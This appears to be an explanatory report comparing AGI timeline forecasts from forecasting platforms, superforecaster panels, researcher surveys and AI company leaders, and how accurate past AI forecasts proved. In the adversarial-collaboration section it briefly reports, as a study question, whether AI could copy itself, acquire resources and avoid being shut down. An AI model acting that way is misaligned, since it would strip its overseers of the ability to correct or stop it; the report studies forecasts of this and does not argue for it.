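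Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, gave AGI a 65% chance by 2028 in late November 2026, according to Inc. Russia, which does not give his definition. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has predicted AGI by the end of 2026, according to the forum post *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*. That post needs some caution because its comparison table gives the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey as 2040, when it was 2047.

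Others have suggested that AGI is already here. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September 2026, shortly after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hinted that Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

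### The forecasts side by side

The table runs from the easiest definition to the hardest, though this order is a matter of judgement because the definitions are demanding in different ways. For example, 80,000 Hours points out that Metaculus's stronger question is strict about robotics but doesn't test whether an AI can carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

| Definition, easiest first | Group | Asked | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median |
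|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tests, including an easy Turing test | Metaculus, weaker question | Oct 2026 | about 1,800 | over 75% | over 75% | Sep 2027 |
| Four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | XPT superforecasters | Oct 2022 | 33 | under 5% | about 30% | 2060 |
| Adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human | Samotsvety | Jan 2023 | 8 | 30% | 63% | 2041 |
| Adversarial Turing test, knowledge, programming and robotics | Metaculus, stronger question | Spring 2023 | – | under 50% | over 50% | Oct 2031 |
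| The same | Metaculus, stronger question | Oct 2026 | about 1,900 | about 50% | over 75% | Nov 2030 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | XPT superforecasters | Oct 2022 | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | about 2077 |
| Outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | 60 on panel | – | over 40% | about 2054 |
| The same | LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | about 340 on panel | under 20% | 40% | about 2057 |
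| Nobel-level ability in most disciplines | Anthropic | Mar 2025 | company view | – | – | late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Can rediscover Einstein's 1905 physics | Hassabis | Oct 2026 | 1 | – | – | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Transforms the world as much as cheap AI workers in every job would | Samotsvety | Sep 2022 | 11 | under 32% | about 38% | about 2068 |
| The same | Good Judgment superforecasters | May 2023 | 21, plus later joiners | under 12% | about 19% | about 2085 |
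| Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | AI Impacts survey | Dec 2024 | 1,580 | – | over 50% | 2042 |
| Every occupation can be automated | AI Impacts survey | Dec 2024 | 1,580 | – | under 50% | 2098 |
| None given | Legg | Nov 2026 | 1 | at least 65% | at least 65% | – |
| None given | Musk | by 2026 | 1 | – | – | end of 2026 |

Figures marked "about" in the last three columns mostly come from drawing a straight line between published points, which tends to make the medians slightly late. The LEAP medians include the chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The LEAP headcounts are the size of the panel in 2025, so fewer people may have answered the AGI question. All the lab leaders except Legg gave dates without saying how likely they were, so their entries may not be medians.

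### How much the definitions explain

Harder definitions tend to go with later dates, but with many exceptions. For the forecasting groups and the researcher survey, using Metaculus's latest figures, the rank correlation between the difficulty of the definition and the median date is about 0.6, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Adding Anthropic and Hassabis lowers it to about 0.4. With so few rows, judging the order of difficulty differently could change these numbers noticeably.

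Comparing two definitions within a single group measures the effect of the definition more cleanly, since the people and the date stay the same. On Metaculus, moving from the weaker question to the stronger one added a little over three years to the forecast. Among the XPT superforecasters, moving from the four tests to Bostrom's verdict added about 17 years. In the AI Impacts survey, moving from all tasks to all occupations added 56 years, although logically it should have added none.

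The harder question had the largest proportional effect on Metaculus, where it made the wait nearly five times as long, compared with about four times in the AI Impacts survey and one and a half times in the XPT. People who expect AGI soon can therefore disagree by only a few years even if they define it very differently.

The biggest exception to the order is the AI Impacts figure of 2042. Its definition covers every task, including physical ones, but its date is about 15 years earlier than that of the LEAP experts, who considered only non-physical work. The AI Impacts respondents also answered more than a year before the LEAP experts, before much of the recent progress. The gap may be partly because AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, while LEAP's question allows for wars and other disasters. LEAP's experts also include economists and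 policy specialists, who may expect slower change than people who build AI.

### How much the date asked explains

The median on Metaculus's stronger AGI question moved about 26 years earlier between spring 2022 and spring 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The XPT closed just before ChatGPT's release, and its superforecasters' median of 2060 was only about three years later than Metaculus's spring 2022 median. The two definitions of AGI are similar but not the same, contrary to 80,000 Hours, because the XPT's includes skill at an Atari game and Metaculus's includes robotics.

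Much of the present 30-year gap between the XPT and Metaculus could therefore be due to when the XPT forecast was made. Superforecasters asked the same question in 2026 would probably give an earlier date. But timing can't explain the whole gap, because Good Judgment's panel made its last updates after GPT-4 came out and still gave a median of about 2085, though for a harder definition.

AI researchers' forecasts also moved earlier in this period, but by less than half as much as those on Metaculus. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence moved 12 years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, which left the two groups much further apart than before. Metaculus users can change a forecast on any day, so a surge of excitement shows up there quickly. Each AI Impacts survey records the views of whoever answered that round.

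### Where people simply disagree

Samotsvety's 32% and Good Judgment's 12% were for nearly the same definition and target date, so the gap was mostly a difference of opinion. Samotsvety's median in January 2023 was 2041, while the open Metaculus community's that spring was October 2031, even though the community's definition also included robotics. GPT-4 came out between the two forecasts, and Metaculus users were moving their dates earlier at the time, so the community's January median was probably somewhat later than 2031. Even so, the community seems to have expected AGI sooner than Samotsvety did. Samotsvety's forecast therefore looks unusually early only beside those of other superforecasters. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus, like Samotsvety, attracts people with an unusual interest in AI.

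Researchers in the Cybernews poll disagreed even though they were given the same definition in the same week. About one in five thought AGI already existed, while 3.9% thought it was impossible. Part of the disagreement was over whether today's AI already meets the definition. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar divide in interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers disagreed about timelines, and academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading labs that AI would set off explosive growth.

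Differences in definition make the lab leaders' earlier dates harder to explain. Hassabis expects an AI capable of Einstein's discoveries by about 2029. The LEAP experts gave only a 20% chance that AI would outperform strong professionals in every desk job by 2039, though that is surely an easier test. Either Hassabis isn't applying his own test when he gives a date, or he expects much faster progress than the panel does.

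### Overlapping groups and hidden differences

The rows of the table are overlapping samples of opinion, because the superforecaster panels drew on much the same pool of people and any of them could also forecast on Metaculus. One person could have contributed to four or five rows, and outsiders can't tell who did because most of these forecasts are anonymous.

The commentators and forecasters also overlap. Todd (2026), who wrote the 80,000 Hours article comparing these groups, mentions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he joined the LEAP panel in August 2025.

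A single median also doesn't show how much a group's members disagree. Samotsvety's median is 2041, but the range of its members' personal medians is wider than the gap between Samotsvety and several other groups.

The medians also depend on how they were calculated. In the AI Impacts surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement. Metaculus and Samotsvety each combine their forecasts in a different way. Applying one method to all the groups would require every person's answers, and the groups' definitions would still differ.

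Predictions that don't define AGI are the hardest to use. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines one from outside the labs, the forecast of AGI in 2027 in investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*. The report grades its own predictions every year, and it rated two of last year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. But it doesn't define AGI, so Lee asks how anyone could grade this prediction a year from now. Musk's prediction, whose deadline is the end of 2026, has the same problem.

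## Why have generalist superforecasters put AGI later than AI insiders?

In the XPT, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, and experts gave 2046. Good Judgment's forecast implies about 2085 for AGI, while most heads of AI companies who name a year now choose one before 2030. The superforecasters are generalists who forecast many subjects, whereas the insiders build AI or spend most of their working time studying it.

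The two best-supported explanations are that generalists tend to expect the world to change slowly and that several of the insider groups drew on people who already thought AGI was near. The generalists' habit of starting from base rates explains less than it seems to, because their forecasts for the next few years were lower than the base rates.

### Laplace's rule

Good forecasters often begin by asking how frequently similar events have happened in the past. AGI has never happened, so the only record is a run of years in which researchers tried and failed. Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability. It treats each year as one try with the same unknown chance of success, p, and initially assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

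Each failure makes high values of p less plausible. After n failures in a row, the chance of m more is

∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Researchers usually date their field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2022 they had been trying for 67 years. The chance of AGI within the next m years is then

1 − 68 / (68 + m) = m / (68 + m)

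For 2030, when m is 8, the chance is 8/76, or 11%. It rises to 28/96, or 29%, for 2050 and 78/146, or 53%, for 2100. It reaches 50% in 2090, when m is 68.

Some members of Samotsvety gave substantial weight to this rule in January 2023, and to a refinement of it called semi-informative priors. The refinement deals with an odd feature of Laplace's rule, which would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the very first year of research. A semi-informative prior replaces the 50% with a lower figure, f, based on limited outside information, such as how often ambitious research programmes reach their goals. It still ignores how AI itself is progressing. Tom Davidson, who also built the toy model of faster AI research, developed the approach. The formula becomes

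P = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

Setting f to 50% gives Laplace's rule again. Setting it to 1% cuts the chance of AGI by 2050 from 29% to 14%.

| Method or group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative prior, 1% in the first year | 5% | 14% | 32% |
| Laplace's rule, one try per year | 11% | 29% | 53% |
| Laplace's rule, 4% more tries each year | 28% | 68% | 96% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 30% | 63% | 82% |
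| XPT superforecasters, Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

Samotsvety's average probability of AGI was almost three times the rule's for 2030 and about twice the rule's for 2050. All eight members gave higher probabilities than the rule at all three dates, including F9, whose median of 2060 was the latest, so none of them relied on the rule alone. A member who gave the rule half the weight and still reached the team's average of about 30% for 2030 must have estimated about 50% from other considerations.

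### The objection from growth

Laplace's rule treats 1960 and 2022 as equally good chances to build AGI, although developers in 2022 had far more computing power, money and staff. One remedy is to count units of effort instead of years. If effort has grown by 4% a year since 1956 and continues to do so, the rule gives a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 and 68% by 2050, close to Samotsvety's forecast. With growth of 10% a year, it gives 53% by 2030.

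But this makes the answer depend almost entirely on how someone measures effort. If they use computing power, and computing power doubles every year, next year will contain about as much effort as all previous years together. The rule will then give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 12 months, which few people would accept. Someone who counts calendar years makes the opposite mistake of assuming that the extra computing power has made no difference.

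The other members of Samotsvety had good reason to move to year-by-year reasoning. Under Laplace's rule, the only fact about AI that matters is that AGI has not arrived, so the release of ChatGPT would not have changed the forecast. Thinking through each year lets a forecaster use such evidence, but it also leaves more room for error because she has to judge how close today's AI is to AGI.

### Why base rates don't explain the latest dates

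Laplace's rule could explain why a forecaster would give AGI a median date of 2090, but not the shape of the generalists' forecasts. The XPT superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030, about a tenth of the probability Laplace's rule gives. A semi-informative prior can also produce 1% by 2030 if its first-trial probability is about 1 in 700, but it then gives only 9% by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 74.8%.

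Good Judgment's panel is similar, though less extreme. It gave AGI a 12% chance by the start of 2043, compared with 23% from the rule. The two were almost the same for 2070 (40% and 41%), and the panel was higher for 2100 (60% and 53%).

Both panels thought AGI was very unlikely soon and much more likely later. A forecaster who followed Laplace's rule would instead lower the annual chance slightly with every year of failure. The superforecasters must therefore have had a view of how AI would develop, in which important pieces were still missing in 2022. The 1% forecast is also partly due to how the question was resolved, since it depended on Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI existed, which might have taken him years.

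### Knowledge of AI and time spent on the question

The generalists may have known too little about AI. After the XPT, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a few months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was not enough time to absorb them.

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, focused on the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, so it bears on AGI dates only indirectly. But it is the most thorough attempt to explain why superforecasters and AI specialists disagree.

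FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had given good reasons. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

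The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how advanced AI could transform the world, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarised each other's views, then looked for "cruxes", questions that would usually be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes.

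The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even this small convergence had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to governments and the public responding more strongly to AI after GPT-4 came out. Only one cited something close to a sceptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

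The result is strong evidence against the idea that superforecasters would agree with insiders if they heard the arguments. The two camps could summarise each other's positions well, and the sceptics had worked longer. The sceptics may still have lacked technical judgement, which is harder to acquire in 80 hours. When FRI asked about the future price of computing power, one sceptic said they were "operating completely outside of my area of expertise". Some AGI dates, such as those from Ajeya Cotra's model, depend directly on forecasts of computing power.

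LEAP provides another test, because its experts differ in how much they know about AI. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on questions about AI progress. The difference was statistically significant in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), and about 5% would be expected by chance. The groups were fairly small, so the test could have missed modest differences. Still, if technical knowledge led people to expect AGI much sooner, the computer scientists should have stood out from the economists. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that knowledge gave the XPT's experts no overall lead in accuracy when the first questions resolved.

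### What divided the two camps

The collaboration's other questions show where the disagreement lay. These are the median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| "Powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
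| Extinction, a halved population or very low wellbeing because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

FRI defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to many definitions of AGI. The two camps gave it almost the same chance of arriving by 2100, but they differed by 405 years on when AI would replace humans as the main influence on the future. The sceptics seem to have expected very capable AI this century and a long wait before it took over that role.

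However, forecasters who agree about 2100 can still expect different dates. One might reach 50% in 2035 and another in 2070, and both could give 90% by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues listed how long AI would take to far surpass humans in all relevant domains as one of the main causes of the disagreement, so the camps did disagree about some dates.

The 405-year gap is hard to interpret too. In a comment on Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues' 2024 summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Ryan Greenblatt asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that faithfully served their interests, or gradually turned themselves into machines. He thought forecasts of displacement depended on many such matters and were a poor guide to how powerful AI would be. Two people who expect AGI on the same date could therefore give displacement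 dates centuries apart.

The organisers traced much of the remaining disagreement to general beliefs about the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals when humans reached new continents. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

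One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would have made the sceptics more worried, and a no would have made the concerned group less worried. But learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI abilities were even weaker cruxes, so better AI benchmarks alone would not have resolved the disagreement.

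FRI chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is not evidence about superforecasters in general. The participants were probably also harder to persuade than average as a result. A version of the study was later published in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

### Slow progress and slow adoption

The reasons LEAP panelists wrote in 2025 illustrate the expectation of slow change. The quotations Murphy and colleagues published on this point come from the experts, so they can't prove what superforecasters were thinking, but the experts' disagreements resemble those between superforecasters and AI insiders.

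Panelists often drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. One wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five. Another thought the same period had brought immense progress, and that five more years could produce highly autonomous systems. One complained that people "don't think in exponentials", while another pointed out that bacteria also grow exponentially, but only until they run out of room.

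Some reasons for expecting slow progress are technical, such as the view that AI would need a new kind of model to reach even FRI's moderate scenario, while others concern the world outside the technology. "Radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years," one expert wrote, adding that every job looks easy to people who don't do it. Others mentioned regulation, or wondered how AI would deliver things people want, such as cheaper and better healthcare.

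If AGI is defined by ability, only the first kind of reason should delay it. LEAP's definition requires a product on the market that can do the work, whether or not many firms use it. Good Judgment's definition required AI to transform the world, so slow adoption should delay the date.

Superforecasters seem more doubtful than experts about adoption, at least of self-driving cars. In the first LEAP surveys, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Experts who gave high figures cited Waymo, a self-driving taxi company whose service was more than doubling every year. Those who gave low figures argued that the cars need adjusting for each city, and even each junction.

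But superforecasters don't expect everything to go slowly. They thought 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, while the experts said 25%. The two groups' forecasts on AI progress were statistically indistinguishable 69% of the time, though the superforecasters expected less progress in most of the other cases. A general expectation of delay would produce this kind of modest gap, which is much smaller than the one between the XPT superforecasters and the lab leaders.

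### Stricter readings of AGI

Generalists might also give later dates because they define AGI more strictly. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration argued that even an AI able to do most cognitive tasks would leave a "long tail" of tasks that still need humans. A forecaster who thinks AGI must do those tasks too could give a date decades later than one who doesn't.

The superforecasters' dates depend on the definition of AGI and on the format of the question. Hadshar reports that in the survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, while about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). The difference was larger among the experts, at 36% and 61%. People who choose "agree" may not mean a probability above 50%, or may have an easier kind of AGI in mind.

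However, different definitions can't explain the gap between superforecasters and experts within the XPT. Both groups saw the same four criteria, which left little room for interpretation, but their medians were 14 years apart.

People can also disagree about how much today's evidence shows. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster benchmark gains than those who expected it later. But someone who expects the same gains as an insider can still forecast a much later date if she thinks benchmarks measure progress towards AGI poorly. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. So people who work in AI do not always forecast early dates.

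The same uncertainty applies to AI's effect on research. In 2025, METR and FRI ran a pilot survey that asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what they would expect to follow from various hypothetical results. METR (2025) explained that even as measurements of AI's research ability improved, people still disagreed considerably about their implications.

### What insiders can see

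Insiders have evidence that outsiders lack. 80,000 Hours says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of AI. This advantage mattered in autumn 2026, when much of METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased models.

But early access can account for only a small part of the difference in dates. A company usually releases its models, or better ones, within months, so seeing them early should move a forecaster's date by only months, unless the models show that progress is speeding up. METR's report did show a speedup, and it moved Lifland's median by about three years. The LEAP superforecasters' median for AGI was 2047, about 20 years later than most lab leaders' dates. Inside information of the kind METR reported would have to move forecasts several times as far to close that gap.

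### What insiders can gain

Predicting early dates can also help lab leaders attract investors, staff and customers. Murphy and colleagues collected some of the leaders' statements. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Elon Musk endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median LEAP expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030. One panelist wrote that Musk had been promising self-driving cars for ages and that the results had always been worse than he said.

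It is hard to test how much money influences AI company leaders' forecasts, because sincere leaders and those who exaggerate may say the same things. But commercial interest doesn't predict their dates very well. In January 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In August, Demis Hassabis, whose company had similar reasons to seem close to AGI, still said it was five to ten years away.

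Employees in the industry don't seem to share their leaders' dates either. Industry staff on the LEAP panel gave about the same forecasts as economists and policy specialists, though few of them worked at a leading AI company, so this is weak evidence about the labs. Many people with no stake in an AI company also expect AGI early, including most of the Metaculus community. Commercial interest is probably a reason to discount lab leaders' statements somewhat, but it can't explain early dates in general.

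### Who chooses to study AGI

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, join groups that discuss it and answer surveys about it. The average forecast in these groups will therefore be earlier than that of equally able people outside them. Samotsvety acknowledged that this might be true of its own members, although its less committed members gave only slightly later dates in 2022.

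The selection was stronger among the insiders in FRI's studies. FRI chose the concerned participants partly for their views, and people who worried about AI recommended them. The XPT's experts also had closer ties to effective altruism than its superforecasters did. One XPT participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote afterwards that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many members expect AGI soon, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI was hype, so he was unprepared to argue against them.

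People who spend longer thinking about AGI may expect it sooner because they have learned more, or because those who expected it late lost interest. These explanations are difficult to separate. The adversarial collaboration is evidence for the second explanation, since the sceptics spent 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their forecasts, but FRI had picked them for being sceptical. A fair test would take superforecasters at random, have half of them study AI for several months and compare the two halves' dates, but nobody has published one.

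Social influence could also keep each group's views in place. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030, which the researchers thought more likely reflected trust in colleagues' reasoning than pressure to conform. Either way, a group can hold on to an early or late date because its members are waiting for each other to change their minds.

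### What changed in 2026

By spring 2026, the LEAP superforecasters no longer put AGI later than the experts did (a median of 2047 against 2050). Their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 had also risen about twice as much as the experts' since 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The change makes base rates an even weaker explanation. Laplace's rule gives a later date with each year that passes without AGI. Its median was 2090 at the end of 2022 and would have been 2096 at the end of 2025. The superforecasters' expectations moved earlier, so if they did start from base rates, they gave the new evidence much more weight.

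Superforecasters, who had been more cautious than AI insiders, changed their views more. This fits the idea that generalists lacked experience of AI in 2022, since by 2026 anyone could use systems far better than those the XPT participants had known. It also fits the sceptics' preference for demonstrations over theory. Superforecasters may have been waiting to see AI do the work, in which case moving to earlier dates was a reasonable response to the evidence they trusted. The adversarial collaboration had offered them mostly arguments, and two months may have been too short for AI progress to add much other evidence.

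Superforecasters still seem to expect slow adoption. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than experts predicted, but still forecast a slightly smaller average impact on society by 2040. This suggests that their remaining disagreement with experts is about what happens after AI becomes capable, though the evidence is weak because both differences are small.

Definitions don't explain the convergence, since LEAP gave both groups the same definition. The choice of experts might explain some of it. The XPT's few AI experts had strong ties to effective altruism, while LEAP's much larger group includes economists and policy specialists, who may expect AGI later. But the superforecasters were more cautious than the same LEAP experts in 2025, so their forecasts must have changed too.

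Slow adoption can't explain the remaining gap with the lab leaders, because LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require wide use. Inside information and commercial interest may each account for a few years. Most of the rest probably comes from disagreement about how hard it will be to get from AI that excels at programming to AI that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job. Neither side can yet measure that difficulty.

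## How well have superforecasters predicted AI progress so far?

Nobody can score the AGI forecasts yet, but superforecasters have also predicted AI test results, the cost of training AI and the revenue of AI companies. Most of the forecasts that have come due were too low. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, as early as it did, in July 2025. By autumn 2026, AI had already passed several of the levels the LEAP panel had forecast for the end of the year. Superforecasters have done better on the wider economy, where they and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect by now.

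### The XPT's questions about AI tests

The XPT asked 172 questions, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025. Four were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results AI went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
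| Mathematical Olympiad, gold-medal standard | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH, school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

"Domain experts" are people forecasting within their own field, so the right-hand column probably comes from the XPT's small group of AI specialists.

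Both groups did badly on the Olympiad, where the Brier score would be 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Both scores are close to the worst possible, although the experts had given the result almost four times as much probability. The four tests in the table are closely related, because the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all of them, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the tests were unrelated, the probability of all four results would be about 1 in 500 based on the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters'.

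Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on MATH and other tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters from the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. In the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The superforecasters had seen a year of results by then, so unfamiliarity with AI only partly explains their error.

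### The cost of training AI

The XPT also included questions about computing power, which bear more directly on AGI because some models, such as Ajeya Cotra's, use forecasts of computing power to estimate when it will arrive. The superforecasters' median forecast was that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* found that this was already too low in 2023, based on estimates by Epoch. Metaculus resolved the first year of its question *Most expensive AI training run by year* at 178. That figure is apparently in millions of dollars and for 2023, which would make it about five times what the superforecasters forecast for 2024.

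The superforecasters' long-run forecast was even lower by comparison. Their medians implied that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, reaching roughly $300 million in 2050. Metaculus users' median for just the second year of their question was already higher, at $379 million.

According to Hadshar, many participants had estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor. They were also unsure what the current cost was. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that when the tournament closed in October 2022, it was unclear how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4. The question counted unreleased models, but the forecasters' written reasons didn't mention them.

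Some participants used outdated data to forecast chip prices and, without realising it, predicted that computing would cost more in future than it already did. Cotra's own estimate was also wrong, though closer.

Software was the only area where the superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra did. They thought the computing power needed to reach a given score on an image-recognition test would halve every 1.6 years, while she expected the computing power needed for transformative AI to halve every 2 to 3.5 years. Epoch's estimate from past data was a halving every nine months.

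These errors affect the date that Hadshar obtained by putting the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. Their forecast of slow growth in spending pushed that date back more than any other input did (to 2080 in one of Hadshar's posts and 2090 in another). The errors have less bearing on the superforecasters' direct answer of 2060, which may not have come from computing costs.

### Accuracy across all 38 questions

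The experts' lead on AI did not make them more accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were only 0.18 standard deviations apart across all 38 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the 3rd percentile.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts about climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters also expected slower change than experts did in AI, where this made them less accurate.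 This suggests that their low AI forecasts came partly from a general habit of expecting slow change.

Assuming that things will continue as they have is usually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants with two simple algorithms, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend algorithm.

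FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants made different long-run forecasts. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. This is limited evidence that accuracy and long-run views are unrelated, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly, which can hide a modest link. The estimates were also of catastrophic risks, so the more accurate forecasters may still have expected AGI earlier or later than the others did.

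### The LEAP panel's forecasts

LEAP began in 2025, when the panelists had seen far more capable AI, but its short-term forecasts have also mostly been low. The outcomes for FrontierMath, revenue and work in this table come from Todd, who is on the panel:

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
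| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours (superforecasters), 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The 32% was Todd's forecast, which was higher than most. He also forecast 97% for 2030, a level AI nearly reached more than three years early. In the panel's first surveys, only 23% of experts expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030.

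LiveCodeBench Pro (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on a changing set of problems from programming contests. The median expert forecast that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey.

The sources disagree about this score. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives 33% for GPT-5.2, while Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. According to a reader's comment under FRI's post, the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53% would mean solving eight, a difference of three problems. FRI used problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd names neither a problem set nor an AI, but his figure most likely comes from a newer set or another system.

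Scores on this test are uncertain because it has so few problems. For an AI that solves a third of such problems on average, luck would typically move the score by about 12 percentage points. The reader added that the four best earlier systems had each solved one problem, three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 raised the total solved by any of the systems from three to five. That is a smaller advance than a jump from 7% to 33% suggests. Still, AI had passed the experts' 14%, or about two problems, before 2026 began.

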